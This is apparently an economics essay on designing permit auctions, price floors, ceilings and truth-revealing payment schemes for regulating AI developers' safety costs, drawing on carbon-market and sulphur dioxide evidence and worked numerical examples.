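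The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power companies in the northeastern United States, has used a soft price ceiling since 2014. It sells most of its permits in quarterly auctions. If the price would exceed a published trigger, RGGI releases permits from a reserve until the price falls to the trigger or the reserve runs out. Khezr and MacKenzie's *Permit Market Auctions with Allowance Reserves* lists the results for the first two years. In 2014 the trigger was $4 and the reserve held 5 million permits. The first auction used the whole reserve and cleared at $4.00. With the reserve empty, the other three cleared above the trigger, at between $4.88 and $5.21. In 2015 the trigger was $6 and the reserve held 10 million permits. The third auction used the whole reserve and cleared at $6.02, and the next, with no reserve left to hold the price down, cleared at $7.50.

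RGGI later planned a soft floor as well. *Mind your Ps and Qs!* (Friesen, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2020) describes the design for 2021. The annual cap was about 75 million permits, before an adjustment for permits that firms had saved from earlier years. The auctioneer could release up to 7.5 million more over the year if the price rose above $13, and hold back up to 6.8 million if it fell below $6. No permit would sell for less than $2.38. The two trigger prices would then rise by 7% a year. With both reserves, the annual supply could range from roughly 68 million permits to a firm limit of roughly 83 million.

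### What the regulator learns from trading

A regulator that doesn't ask developers about their costs can still observe what they do. Weitzman argues that firms have a reason to distort what they say about their costs while the rules are being planned, but cannot really disguise the facts once the rules are in force, as long as the regulator can accurately monitor their output and true operating costs. The previous section gave reasons to doubt that anyone could monitor an AI developer's true costs. A permit market makes this less of a problem, because a developer that buys a permit for $50 million instead of delaying a product has shown that the delay would cost it at least that much.

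Each trading period gives the regulator one point on the permit demand curve. If permits trade between the floor and the ceiling, the regulator sees the price at which developers want exactly 50 permits. If the price sits on the floor and developers return ten permits, the regulator learns that they want 40 at $40 million. In the three-case example, one point is enough because the regulator knows the slope of the curve and needs to find only its height. If the regulator does not know the slope, it must again guess the curve's shape.

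Several years under different caps would give more points, but they would all lie on one curve only if costs stayed the same. If a regulator joined points from before and after Anthropic made its classifiers much cheaper to run, the resulting curve would be wrong for both periods.

Trading can reveal differences between firms' costs more reliably than the level of the whole cost curve. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the Indian state of Gujarat to launch the first market for particulate pollution, in the city of Surat, and ran it as a randomised trial (*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries*, 2025). The sample was 292 industrial plants, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of an Emissions Trading Scheme on Economic Growth*. About half entered the market and the rest stayed under the old limits.

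Plants for which cutting pollution was expensive bought permits and polluted above the old uniform limit, while plants that could cut it cheaply sold permits and polluted less. The regulator did not have to work out which plants had high costs. Greenstone and colleagues report that plants in the market held enough permits to cover their emissions 99% of the time, while plants under the old rules met their limits 66% of the time. In an earlier draft, they report that emissions fell by 20% to 30% relative to the control group. According to *Reducing air pollution*, a podcast summary of the trial, the cost of cutting pollution fell by 12%. Greenstone and colleagues calculate that a market covering all 906 plants in the city that burn coal and other solid fuels would bring benefits at least 25 times its costs.

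Bids in a market like this can serve as cost data if each plant is too small to affect the price. That assumption is reasonable for most of the roughly 150 plants in this market, but much weaker in a market with a handful of large buyers.

### Bidding when the limits are known

Large bidders can push an auction price away from their true costs even if the regulator never changes its rules. Most permit auctions charge every winner the same price, the price at which demand equals supply. Khezr and MacKenzie start from an established result about such auctions, using a basic model in which all firms place the same value on permits and know that value, but the regulator does not. Each firm bids high for its own share of the permits. To win more than its share, a rival would have to outbid those offers and pay the higher price on every permit it bought, so no firm tries. The auction can therefore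 clear at any price between the floor and the permits' true value, and the firms would all prefer the floor.

Suppose a regulator auctions 50 permits with a floor of $40 million and true demand is 100 − x. With honest bids, the price is $50 million. With bids of the kind just described, developers can get the same 50 permits for $40 million each. They save $500 million, and the regulator concludes that the marginal cost of safety is $10 million lower than it is. Without the floor, the price could drop further and make the regulator's estimate even less accurate.

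A reserve of extra permits, released when the price reaches a trigger, gives bidders a reason to push the price up to that trigger, so adding a reserve can raise the price it was meant to hold down. In Khezr and MacKenzie's model, the price never ends above the trigger, and the reserve is used in only one equilibrium, where the auction clears exactly at the trigger and sells every permit in the reserve. The two RGGI auctions that used the reserve came very close to this outcome, though two auctions are limited evidence. Honest bids could have produced a price of $4.00 and a sold-out reserve only by coincidence, since slightly lower demand would have left some reserve permits unsold and slightly higher demand would have raised the price.

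Friesen and colleagues tested RGGI's two-sided design in a laboratory with 136 people, mostly students. Groups of four bid for up to six permits over 25 rounds. The experimenters gave each bidder a random value per permit between $0 and $10, and in the main version set the triggers at $3.33 and $6.66. Clearing prices clustered at the two triggers. When the experimenters lowered the bottom trigger to $2.00, the average price fell from $4.45 to $3.76, even though the range of bidders' values had not changed.

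Some of this would happen with honest bids, because the rules add or withdraw permits until the price reaches a trigger. But Friesen and colleagues also looked at individual bids and concluded that bidders were aiming at the triggers. Either way, a regulator would have learned less about the bidders' values from a price of $6.66 in this auction than from the same price in an auction with a fixed supply.

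In California's carbon market, the price floor has mattered more than the ceiling. The auction floor rises every year, and CFA Institute finds that it usually binds, with clearing prices close to it. When some permits go unsold at the floor, the regulator still learns how many permits firms want at that price, but the regulator, rather than the bidding, has set the price.

California also illustrates how free allocation can make an auction's price less informative. In a consignment auction, firms receive free permits, must offer them for sale, and keep the proceeds. *Consignment auctions*, by Khezr and MacKenzie, shows that in equilibrium each firm buys back the number of permits it put in. The firm receives as much from selling permits as it pays to buy them, so it does not care whether the price is $10 or $100, and the price does not clearly reflect its costs.

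### When today's trades set tomorrow's limits

The discussion so far has assumed that the price floor and ceiling stay fixed. If the regulator revises them based on past trades, developers again have a reason to mislead it.

Suppose the regulator knows the slope of the demand curve and sets each year's cap from last year's price. True demand is 100 − x, and permits would trade at $50 million under the cap of 50. If developers push the price up to $60 million, the regulator infers a demand of 110 − x and raises the cap to 55. When permits are allocated for free, the higher price costs developers little as a group, because any amount one developer overpays goes to another. The looser cap then saves the group about $238 million a year in safety costs. If the regulator auctions the permits, developers pay an extra $500 million in the first year. The looser cap then lowers their total bill by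 about $263 million a year, so the manipulation is profitable only if the new cap lasts at least two years. An auction therefore discourages price manipulation, but less so the longer each cap stays in force.

Moledina, Coggins and colleagues (2003), in *Dynamic environmental policy with strategic firms*, analysed permits and taxes under a regulator that updates its policy from past results without suspecting that firms act strategically. Under permits, firms push the permit price up to get more permits later. Under a tax, firms cut pollution by more than the tax justifies, so that the regulator will think cutting is easy and lower the tax. Developers would want to misreport their costs in the same two directions, overstating or understating them. Taxes do less damage than permits if the firm with low costs controls the permit price, and permits do less damage if the firm with high costs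 controls it.

The effect on a tax can be large and hard to see. *Experimental evidence on dynamic pollution tax policies* (Vossler, Suter and Poe, 2013) uses a rule that raises the tax by a fixed amount α for every unit of total pollution above a target and lowers it by α for every unit below. If N identical firms look ahead, the tax settles below their true marginal cost by αX\*/(Nδ), where X\* is the target and δ is the rate at which firms discount the future. With five identical developers, a target of 50, an α of $0.1 million and a discount rate of 10% per period, the tax settles at $40 million instead of $50 million, and total risk is still exactly 50. A regulator that saw its target met would have no obvious reason to suspect that the marginal cost of safety was $10 million higher than the tax. With 50 developers, the error would be only $1 million.

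Vossler and colleagues then tried the rule on 160 students. In the later rounds, groups met the pollution target on average under every version, but the tax rates they ended up with differed a good deal. This pattern fits a mixture of players who looked ahead and players who considered only the current round. Looking ahead isn't always better for an individual firm, because a firm that cuts extra pollution bears the whole cost while its rivals also get the lower tax.

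Firms may also hide low costs by doing no more than the law requires. Ambec and Coria model a firm that faces both a pollution tax and a limit on its emissions. If the firm can cut emissions cheaply, the tax makes it worthwhile to cut them below the limit. This reveals its low costs, and the regulator tightens the limit. A firm that expects this may simply meet the limit. It is most tempted to do so if it would have gone only slightly below the limit, because it then loses almost nothing by hiding its costs. Economists call this a ratchet effect. A higher tax weakens it, since a firm that hides its costs pays tax on more pollution.

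Swedish rules on nitrogen oxides give some evidence that regulators do use such information. Sweden introduced a national tax on emissions from large boilers in 1992, while local authorities set each boiler's limit. Ambec and Coria found that the average limit became 48% stricter after 1992 for 516 taxed boilers and 31% stricter for 225 untaxed boilers. But the tax applied to larger boilers, so the authorities may have had other reasons to treat them more strictly.

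Pizer and Prest are more hopeful in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*. They argue that if firms can trade permits across time, today's price follows the price they expect later. A government that keeps revising the number of permits can use this link to reach the best outcome in every period. In Weitzman's 2018 model, by contrast, the regulator cannot revise its rules during the two periods covered, and either a fixed price or a fixed cap always beats permits that firms can save or borrow. Even with revisions, a developer large enough to move today's price could use the link between current and expected prices for its own benefit.

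The regulator could remove the reason for strategic trading by promising to ignore what it learns and keep its price limits for many years. It would then have to rely on its first estimate, which in AI might be out of date within months. Developers would also have to believe the promise. RGGI reviewed its programme in 2012 and again in 2017, and each review added a new reserve with its own trigger price.

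## Floors and ceilings calculated from cost reports

A regulator with a poor estimate of safety costs can ask developers to report their costs and calculate its rules from the reports. If it then sold the permits at an ordinary auction, developers would exaggerate their costs, as explained earlier. *To Tell the Truth* (Kwerel, 1977) adds a price floor that rises with the reported costs, so exaggerating gets developers more permits but also raises the price.

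### The scheme step by step

The regulator first announces the formula it will apply to the reports. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980), in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, expect that firms would tend to exaggerate their costs if they didn't know the formula, so keeping it secret probably wouldn't make their reports more honest.

Each developer then reports its permit demand curve. The regulator adds the curves together and finds the quantity and price at which reported demand meets marginal harm. It issues that number of permits and offers to buy back any unused permit at that price. Developers buy permits, trade them, and remove whatever risk their permits do not cover.

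Montero (2006), in *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons*, restates the regulator's two choices as one equation:

s = P̂(l) = D′(l)

Here l is the number of permits, s is the buy-back price, P̂ is the reported demand curve and D′ is marginal harm.

In the running example, true demand is 100 − x and marginal harm is x. The table compares honest reports with an understatement and an overstatement, assuming developers buy every permit at the market price. Prices and costs are in millions of dollars, and the amount paid for permits is net of buy-backs.

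| Total reported demand | Permits issued | Buy-back price | Market price | Permits used | Paid for permits | Cost of safety | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 − x | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 1,800 | 4,200 |
| 100 − x (true) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| 120 − x | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 1,800 | 4,200 |

If developers report 80 − x, the regulator issues 40 permits. The fortieth is worth $60 million to them, so nobody accepts the $40 million buy-back offer, and competition for permits pushes the price up to $60 million. If they report 120 − x, the regulator issues 60 permits, and the sixtieth is worth $40 million to them. They sell 20 permits back at $60 million each, and the market price can't fall below that buy-back price. Either false report costs the developers $450 million.

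### Why the truth gives the lowest price

The proof works for any downward-sloping demand curve and any upward-sloping harm curve. Suppose the regulator has issued l permits, and write P(l) for what the last of them is really worth to developers. If P(l) is above the buy-back price, developers keep all the permits and the market price is P(l). If P(l) is below it, developers sell permits back until the last one they keep is worth the buy-back price, which then becomes the market price. Since the buy-back price equals marginal harm at l, the market price is

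p = max{P(l), D′(l)}

Reports affect this price only by changing the number of permits, l. As l rises, P(l) falls and D′(l) rises, so the larger of the two is lowest where the curves cross. The regulator issues that number of permits when the reports add up to the true demand curve.

A developer that buys its permits and is too small for its trades to influence the market always prefers a lower price. When the price rises by $1 million, it pays $1 million more for each permit it keeps, and it can avoid paying only by doing safety work it would otherwise have found too expensive. If the other developers report honestly, its own honest report completes the true curve and leads to the lowest possible price. It does not need to know the others' costs.

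Suppose ten identical developers make up the market, so each wants five permits at $50 million. If one of them overstates its demand by four permits at every price, total reported demand becomes 104 − x. The regulator issues 52 permits, the price rises to $52 million, and the developer's total cost rises from $375 million to about $385 million. If it instead understates its demand by four permits, the regulator issues 48, the price is again $52 million, and the developer loses the same amount.

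### When developers expect others to lie

By this argument, honesty is best for each developer if the others are honest, so truthful reporting is an equilibrium. A developer that expects the others to exaggerate by four permits in total should understate by four, so that the sum is correct. Montero notes that Kwerel recognised such "offsetting lies" as further equilibria. The regulator would still set the right cap but would be wrong about each liar's costs. Montero finds it hard to see how firms could coordinate on these lies without knowing the true total.

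Poor coordination would do more damage. If each of the ten developers expects the others to exaggerate their demand by four permits in total, and understates its own by four to compensate, total reported demand is 60 − x. The regulator then issues 30 permits, which trade at $70 million. Each developer's cost rises from $375 million to $455 million, even though each chose the best report given what it expected from the others.

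Dasgupta and colleagues do not object to an equilibrium in which a developer's honesty depends on its rivals' honesty. But they point out that other payment rules make honesty a dominant strategy, so a developer need not guess what its rivals will report.

### Free permits

The proof also assumes that developers lose when the permit price rises, but a developer that receives free permits and sells some back gains from a higher price.

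If the regulator gives away the permits in the example and developers report 120 − x, they receive 60 permits. They use 40 and sell 20 back for $1,200 million. Their safety work costs $1,800 million, so their net cost is $600 million, compared with $1,250 million under honest reports. Individual developers also gain from overstating. If each of the ten receives a tenth of the permits, a developer that overstates by four permits saves about $11 million, whereas the same overstatement cost it about $10 million in the earlier case.

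Developers gain even more from bigger lies. If they report 200 − x, they receive 100 permits and sell all of them back at $100 million each. They collect $10 billion and spend $5 billion removing every unit of risk, including units that cost almost $100 million to remove and would have caused almost no harm.

Montero proves that free allocation leads to only one equilibrium outcome, in which reports drive the number of permits and the buy-back price as high as the rules allow. He assumes that the regulator has set a maximum buy-back price, which also limits the number of permits. When reports exaggerate total demand, developers receive more permits than they want to use at the buy-back price, so at least some of them gain from keeping the price at its maximum. Those developers report unlimited demand. Others may lose from the high price, but they cannot offset an unlimited report, because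 the lowest demand they can report is zero.

In the running example, a maximum of $60 million would limit developers' gain from lying to $650 million, but they would still have a reason to lie. Kwerel's scheme may also fail if permits are allocated for free, which governments often prefer.

### Low bids at auction

The regulator therefore has to sell the permits, and the scheme works only if the sale produces a competitive price. In a uniform-price auction, the obvious method, all winners pay the same price, but bidders can keep that price low, as described earlier. Montero cites 1979 work by the economist Robert Wilson showing that this can happen even with many bidders.

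A large bidder has a reason to ask for fewer permits than it wants. Suppose a developer would buy 20 permits at $50 million each, and the last two are worth $51 million and $53 million to it. If it bids for only 18 and the price falls to $47 million, it gives up $4 million of profit on the last two and saves $54 million on the other 18. Economists call this demand reduction. Bidders don't need to agree on it in advance, since each gains from it separately.

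*Demand Reduction in Multiunit Auctions* (List and Lucking-Reiley) presents evidence of demand reduction from a field experiment with sports cards. The auction format can also matter. *Collusion in Auctions for Emission Permits* (Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues, 2009) uses laboratory permit auctions to compare two kinds of sealed-bid auction with a "clock" auction, in which the price rises in steps. The clock auction raised less money than either sealed-bid auction, whether or not bidders could talk to each other.

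Real auctions rarely show whether firms are bidding less than the permits are worth to them. California's first carbon auction, in November 2012, had a price floor of $10. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's press release *Results from California’s first cap-and-trade auction indicate strong market* (2012), all 23.1 million permits for 2013 sold at $10.09, but only 5.6 million of the 39.5 million permits for 2015 sold, at exactly $10. Even honest bids would have left the 2015 price at the floor if firms did not want that many permits so early. The 2013 price is more suggestive of underbidding, but a regulator that did not know the firms' costs could not tell whether $10.09 was low.

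Kwerel's scheme fails when bids are low. Developers who expect to buy permits for almost nothing, and can sell them back at the price calculated from cost reports, have nearly the same incentive to exaggerate their costs as developers who receive permits for free.

The regulator could drop the buy-back offer and use the reported price as a reserve price, below which it sells no permits. This removes the profit from reselling permits to the government, but developers now gain by understating their costs instead of overstating them. Suppose bidding always settles at the reserve price. With honest reports, developers buy 50 permits at $50 million each, for a total cost of $3,750 million, as before. If they report 80 − x, the regulator offers 40 permits with a reserve price of $40 million each. Developers then pay $1,600 million for permits and $1,800 million for safety, a total of $3,400 million.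 Montero describes the expected low price as a device that coordinates the firms to act like a single buyer holding down its own price.

Understating costs helps developers only up to a point, because each further understatement leaves them with fewer permits and more safety work. Their total cost is lowest, at about $3,333 million, when they report about 67 − x and receive 33 permits at $33 million each. Risk then falls to 33 units instead of the 50 the regulator intended, and the extra safety work costs developers more than the harm it prevents.

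The regulator could also merge the two stages by treating the auction bids as the cost reports and choosing the number of permits after seeing them. Montero shows that firms would still have an incentive to bid low unless there were infinitely many of them. His own auction, which the next section explains, adds a refund to correct this incentive.

### Adding a price ceiling

Kwerel's scheme has a floor but no ceiling. The calculations below are an original, unpublished extension of his argument. They return to his assumption that developers buy permits at a competitive market price, and also assume that the regulator can sell extra permits whenever the price reaches the ceiling.

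The simplest ceiling would equal the reported price, as the floor does, so the two together would fix the price. If developers report 80 − x, the price is $40 million whatever their true demand. They buy 60 permits for $2,400 million and spend $800 million on safety, for a total of $3,200 million instead of $3,750 million. Developers gain from understating their demand because it no longer causes a shortage, and the scheme works like the tax on risk described earlier. They would gain from understating it further, down to reporting no demand at all, which would bring the price to zero.

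The regulator could instead set the ceiling $10 million above the reported price. Developers then gain nothing from a small lie told by the whole group. A report of 80 − x leads to 40 permits and a ceiling of $50 million, so developers pay the same price as if they had reported honestly. But with a report of 60 − x, the ceiling drops to $40 million, and developers' total cost is again $3,200 million.

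Whether one developer can do this alone depends on its size. If one of the ten identical developers reports that it wants no permits, the regulator issues about 47 and sets the ceiling at about $57 million. The market price rises to about $53 million and the liar loses. If a developer with half of total demand tells the same lie, the regulator issues 33 permits and sets the ceiling at about $43 million. The shortage pushes the price up to that ceiling, which is below the $50 million price under honest reporting. The liar's total cost falls from $1,875 million to about $1,697 million. A margin that protects the scheme from small developers may therefore be too narrow to protect it from a large one.

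A ceiling that the regulator fixes before asking for reports avoids this problem if it is above the true price. Suppose the regulator caps the buy-back price at $70 million. The market price is then the smaller of $70 million and max{P(l), D′(l)}, which is never below $50 million. Honest reports still give the lowest price, and the ceiling only limits what developers lose by lying.

If the regulator fixes the ceiling too low, at $45 million for example, the price is $45 million whatever developers report. Developers then have no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, so the regulator cannot rely on their reports. To choose a safe ceiling, the regulator needs an upper bound on the true price, which is easier to estimate than the whole demand curve.

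### How many developers the scheme needs

Dasgupta and colleagues object that Kwerel's proof relies on perfect competition in the permit market, which requires a large number of firms. With a single developer, there is no market to set the price. If that developer pays the reported price for each permit, it understates its demand and ends up with the same 33 permits as the bidders who settled at the reserve price.

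A different weakness arises when there are many developers, because each report then has less effect on the price and a developer loses less by lying. In the example with ten developers, a lie of four permits raised the liar's total cost by 2.6%. If 100 developers shared the same total demand, a lie equally large relative to the developer's size would raise its cost by less than 0.3%, or about $100,000. A developer might accept that loss for an unrelated benefit, such as hiding its technology from rivals who might see the report.

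A regulator facing many firms may not need their cost reports. Dasgupta and colleagues consider firms whose costs are independent random draws from one distribution that the regulator knows. With enough firms, high and low costs balance out, and the regulator can predict the total well. Having many firms would not help if a factor the regulator could not see made safety work cheaper or more expensive for all developers at once. So Kwerel's scheme is most useful when many small developers have costs that depend on the same unknown factor.

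The scheme also treats every risk unit as equally harmful, whichever developer causes it. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that if the harm differs between firms, the regulator generally has to charge them different prices, which encourages a black market. If a permit cost $80 million for a developer whose risks do more damage and $40 million for its rival, the rival could buy extra permits and secretly resell them to the first developer for $60 million, and both would profit. The regulator could instead charge one price and require the first developer to hold two permits per risk unit and its rival one, but it would need to know the right ratio.

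Kwerel's proof requires that each further risk unit cost at least as much to remove as the one before, and this condition fails when safety work comes in large indivisible pieces. Suppose a developer can remove 20 risk units only by installing one monitoring system for $600 million. It wants 20 more permits if they cost less than $30 million each, and none if they cost more. If only ten are available, no price makes its demand equal the supply.

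### The American sulphur dioxide auctions

The best-known test of how permit auction rules affect the honesty of bids concerns sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave power companies most of their permits for free and, from 1993, auctioned about 2.8% of all permits each year. Companies could also offer their own permits at the auction. Bids did not affect the emissions cap, so the case shows only how auction rules can distort bids.

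Under the EPA's unusual rules, each winning buyer paid its own bid. After the EPA's permits went to the highest bidders, the private seller with the lowest asking price received the highest remaining bid, the seller with the next-lowest price received the next-highest bid, and so on.

Suppose that three companies each have one permit to sell, worth $100, $120 and $140 to them, and that the remaining bids are $200, $170 and $150. With honest asking prices, the company with the $140 permit receives $150. If it asks for $90 instead, it moves to the front and receives $200. The other two then have a reason to ask for even less. A uniform price would remove this incentive, because a seller could not get a better bid by lowering its asking price.

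In *EPA's New Emissions Trading Mechanism*, Cason and Plott (1993) ran twelve laboratory markets to compare the EPA's rules with a uniform-price auction. Under the EPA's rules, both buyers and sellers misstated what permits were worth to them, and prices were too low. In the uniform-price auction, bids were more honest, traders captured more of the possible gains from trade, and prices adjusted faster when conditions changed.

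Cason (2010) adds in *What Can Laboratory Experiments Teach Us About Emissions Permit Market Design?* that sellers in the experiment quickly learned to ask for much less than their permits were worth. Some then sold at a loss because their low offers matched them with low bids. The government's audit office, partly persuaded by the experiments, recommended a uniform price in 1994. The EPA asked for comments on the change but kept its rules.

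The uniform-price auction that did well in this experiment is the same general format that Montero warns about, but the two findings are compatible. Cason explains that only traders at the margin affect a uniform price, so most traders gain little by misstating their values. A bidder that wants a large share of the permits is much more likely to be at the margin, and lowering the price saves it money on every permit it buys.

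Outside the laboratory, companies could trade permits without using the auction. In *Auction Design and the Market for Sulfur Dioxide Emissions*, Joskow, Schmalensee and Bailey (1996) criticise the experiments for treating the auction as the whole market. By March 1996, companies had traded about 6.7 million permits privately, compared with 0.8 million sold through the auctions.

The early prices support the experiment less than they first seem to. Two private trades in 1992 were at $265 and $300 per permit, while the main 1993 auction cleared at $131. The 1994 auction cleared at $150, a little over 10% below the private price. Private prices then fell almost exactly to the auction's level, and in 1995 and 1996 the two were virtually identical. Joskow and colleagues think it at least as plausible that forecasts of $250 to $350 had kept private prices too high as that the auction prices were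 too low. They also find that almost no privately offered permits sold in the first two auctions, so low asking prices could not have pulled the price down. If anything, companies that offered permits seem to have asked for too much.

An outside market corrects the auction price, but it also makes bids less informative about companies' costs. Joskow and colleagues explain that when everyone knows the outside price, no buyer will pay more at the auction and no seller will accept less. A company whose own safety costs would justify paying $300 for a permit bids no more than $150 if it can buy one elsewhere for $150. A regulator looking at that bid would learn the market price, which it could already see, and almost nothing about the company's costs under a tighter cap.

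## Payments that make truthful reporting each developer's best choice

Under Kwerel's scheme, honest reporting is a developer's best choice only if the other developers are honest too and nobody can hold down the permit price. A regulator can remove the need for both conditions by charging each developer for the harm that its permits cause to everyone else. Economists call this the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) principle, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves.

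The simplest example is an auction of one painting in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If Anna values the painting at $100 and Ben values it at $80, Anna wins and pays $80, which is what Ben loses by going without it. Her bid determines whether she wins, but not what she pays. If she bid less than $100, she might lose a painting that was worth more to her than its price. If she bid more, she might win it at a price above $100.

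A developer's permits harm society by adding risk and harm other developers by leaving them fewer permits. Suppose the running example has two identical developers. Each would cause 50 risk units if left alone and wants 50 − p/2 permits at a price of $p million each. The best outcome is still 50 permits in total at $50 million each, so each developer gets 25.

Without developer 1, the regulator would issue about 33.3 permits, all to developer 2. With developer 1, it issues 50 and gives each developer 25. So about 16.7 of developer 1's permits are additional, and they add $694 million of harm. The other 8.3 would otherwise have gone to developer 2, which has to spend $347 million more on safety without them. Developer 1 should therefore pay the sum of these two amounts, about $1,042 million, which is less than the $1,250 million its 25 permits would cost at the market price.

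### The tax of 1980

Dasgupta and colleagues turned this principle into a pollution tax. Each firm reports its costs, the regulator works out the best level of pollution for every firm, and each firm then pays a tax that depends on the reports and on its actual pollution. In the terms used here, developer i pays

Tᵢ = D(xᵢ + X₋ᵢ) + C₋ᵢ − Aᵢ

The first term is the total harm when developer i actually causes risk xᵢ and the regulator assigns risk X₋ᵢ to all the others. C₋ᵢ is what the others spend on safety at their assigned risk levels, according to their reports. Aᵢ can be any amount that developer i's report does not affect. Under the VCG principle, it is the lowest sum of harm and safety costs that would be possible without developer i.

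In the two-developer example, total harm is $1,250 million and developer 2 spends $625 million on safety. If developer 2 were alone, harm and safety costs would add up to $833 million. Developer 1's tax is 1,250 + 625 − 833, or $1,042 million, as before.

Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy because it lets the regulator minimise developer i's own total cost. Apart from Aᵢ, which the developer can't change, its tax plus its own safety cost equals total harm plus everyone's safety costs, which is the sum the regulator is trying to minimise. A false report makes the regulator minimise a different sum, and the developer bears the cost of the mistake. If the others have lied, the sum contains their false costs, but developer i still does best by reporting its own true ones.

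Dasgupta and colleagues' tax avoids two weaknesses of Kwerel's scheme. It can handle safety work that comes in large, indivisible pieces. And when the harm differs between developers, it doesn't create a black market, because there are no permits to resell.

They also describe a version for a regulator that receives no reports. It replaces the other firms' reported costs with expected values, so each firm pays for the harm it is expected to cause. The regulator must know how likely different costs are, and each firm's costs must be independent of the others'. The results are generally worse than with reports, because no firm can adjust to the others' actual costs.

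### Montero's auction

Montero applies the same principle to an auction of tradable permits. Each developer submits a sealed demand schedule stating how many permits it wants at each price. The regulator adds up the schedules and finds where total demand meets a supply curve equal to marginal harm. This gives the number of permits and a single clearing price, which every developer pays. The regulator then returns part of each developer's payment, called the payback.

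To calculate developer 1's payback, the regulator first works out how many permits the other bids leave at each price. At a price of $p million, the regulator can issue p permits before marginal harm exceeds the price, and developer 2 asks for 50 − p/2, which leaves 1.5p − 50. No permits are left until the price reaches $33.3 million. The price then rises in a straight line with each further permit, reaching $50 million at the twenty-fifth. The area under this line is 25 permits times an average price of $41.7 million, or $1,042 million. Developer 1 paid $1,250 million at the auction, so it gets back $208 million, or one sixth of its payment.

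This area equals the harm to everyone else because of how the leftover supply is built. At any point on the line, one more permit for developer 1 is either a new permit or one that developer 2 gives up. The damage from the new permit and the loss to developer 2 both equal the price at that point, so adding up the prices adds up the harm. In general, if developer i receives lᵢ permits at price p and Dᵢ(lᵢ) is the area under its leftover supply, the payback share is

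αᵢ = 1 − Dᵢ(lᵢ) / (p·lᵢ)

Developer 1's bid determines where the developer stops on the line but cannot move the line itself. The best place to stop is where one more permit would cost as much as it is worth to the developer, and submitting an honest schedule automatically leads to that point.

If developer 1 asks for ten fewer permits than it really wants at every price, the clearing price drops to $45 million and the developer receives 17.5 permits. Its payment falls to $685 million, but it spends $1,056 million on safety instead of $625 million, so its total cost rises from $1,667 million to $1,742 million. Asking for ten too many also raises its total cost by $75 million. Without the payback, asking for ten too few would have saved it about $31 million.

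Here, a developer does worse by offsetting a rival's exaggeration than by bidding honestly, although offsetting is the best response under Kwerel's scheme. If developer 2 asks for ten permits too many, developer 1's total cost is $1,825 million if it bids honestly and $1,900 million if it tries to offset the excess.

Developers do not need to know the harm curve either. Montero requires only that they believe the regulator will aim for the best outcome, whatever it thinks the harm is.

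### How much of the demand curve the bids reveal

A developer has a strict incentive to be honest only at prices where it thinks the auction might clear. If it is sure the price won't fall below $45 million, it can report anything for lower prices, as long as the number of permits it requests never rises with the price. Montero points out that these misreports don't affect the number of permits or who gets them. But a regulator that wants the curve for other purposes, such as planning for a year when safety work becomes much cheaper, can't rely on that part of the bid.

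These idle parts of a bid still affect what the other developers pay. In the two-developer example, developer 2 could ask for an unlimited number of permits at any price below $45 million. Its own permits and payment would not change, but developer 1's payback would shrink from $208 million to $106 million. A developer has no reason to do this if it only wants to save money, but it does if it wants to weaken a competitor.

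Safety research changes the curve itself. Montero suggests selling the next period's permits before developers invest, and having each developer submit a separate demand schedule for each amount it might spend on research. In his model, developers then bid truthfully and invest the right amount. An AI developer would have to predict how far each possible research budget would lower its costs, which is hard when costs can fall as fast as those of Anthropic's classifiers did.

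### Few bidders and unequal ones

The payback matters most when there are few bidders, since each then has more influence over the price. With n identical developers in the running example, the leftover supply for each one starts at a price of 100(n − 1)/(2n − 1) million dollars and ends at 50 million dollars. The payback share is half the gap between the two prices divided by the final price, or 1/(2(2n − 1)).

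The last column of the table shows what would happen if developers paid the full price and got nothing back. It assumes they can shift their reported demand curves up or down but not change the slope.

| Identical developers | Permits each | Payback share | Total payback ($ million) | Permits issued without paybacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1/2 | 1,250 | 33 |
| 2 | 25 | 1/6 | 417 | 43 |
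| 3 | 16.7 | 1/10 | 250 | 45 |
| 5 | 10 | 1/18 | 139 | 47 |
| 10 | 5 | 1/38 | 66 | 49 |

The number of bidders in an AI auction would depend on where the regulator sets the threshold for coverage. A scheme that covered only OpenAI and Anthropic would have two, and a lower threshold would bring in more. With two bidders, paybacks determine whether the regulator issues 43 permits or 50, but with ten of similar size, paybacks hardly matter.

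If developers differ in size, the fraction of its payment each gets back depends on its share of total demand, not on the number of bidders. A developer with a share s of total demand gets back s/(2(2 − s)) of its payment. In the first section's example, the large developer would cause 80 risk units if left alone, and the small one would cause 20. The large one buys 40 permits and gets back a third of its payment. The small one buys ten and gets back one eighteenth, the same fraction as one of five equal developers. After paybacks, the large developer pays an average of $33 million per permit and the small one $47 million.

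The discount makes sense because the large developer has more to gain from bidding low. This gain is an information rent, a profit that a firm keeps because the regulator doesn't know its costs. But a government would have to explain to the smaller developer why its biggest competitor pays less for the same permit.

Montero also shows that the auction works when the regulator can't adjust the cap to safety costs, as in the AI 2040 plan. With the cap fixed at 50 and two identical developers, each causes harm only by taking permits from the other. Each pays $625 million and gets back half its money instead of a sixth. The auction fails to reveal costs only if there is a single bidder, which can bid nothing and still receive every permit.

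The 1980 tax works less well under a fixed cap. According to Montero, all developers could report that an equal share of the cap would leave them with no safety costs, use exactly that share, and pay no tax. No developer would gain by changing its report, even if some needed permits far more than others.

### When developers bid together

The abstract of the published version of Montero claims that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy "regardless of whether firms behave non-cooperatively or collusively". If the two identical developers form a cartel, their best plan is for one to submit their true combined demand curve while the other bids for no permits. The joint bidder then faces the whole harm curve, as a single developer would, and pays $1,250 million, exactly the harm from its 50 permits. Bidding separately, the two would pay $2,083 million. The cartel saves $833 million at the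 government's expense, but the regulator still issues the right number of permits.

The regulator learns the two developers' combined demand curve but nothing about either developer separately. This is enough to set the cap, but not to compare the developers' costs.

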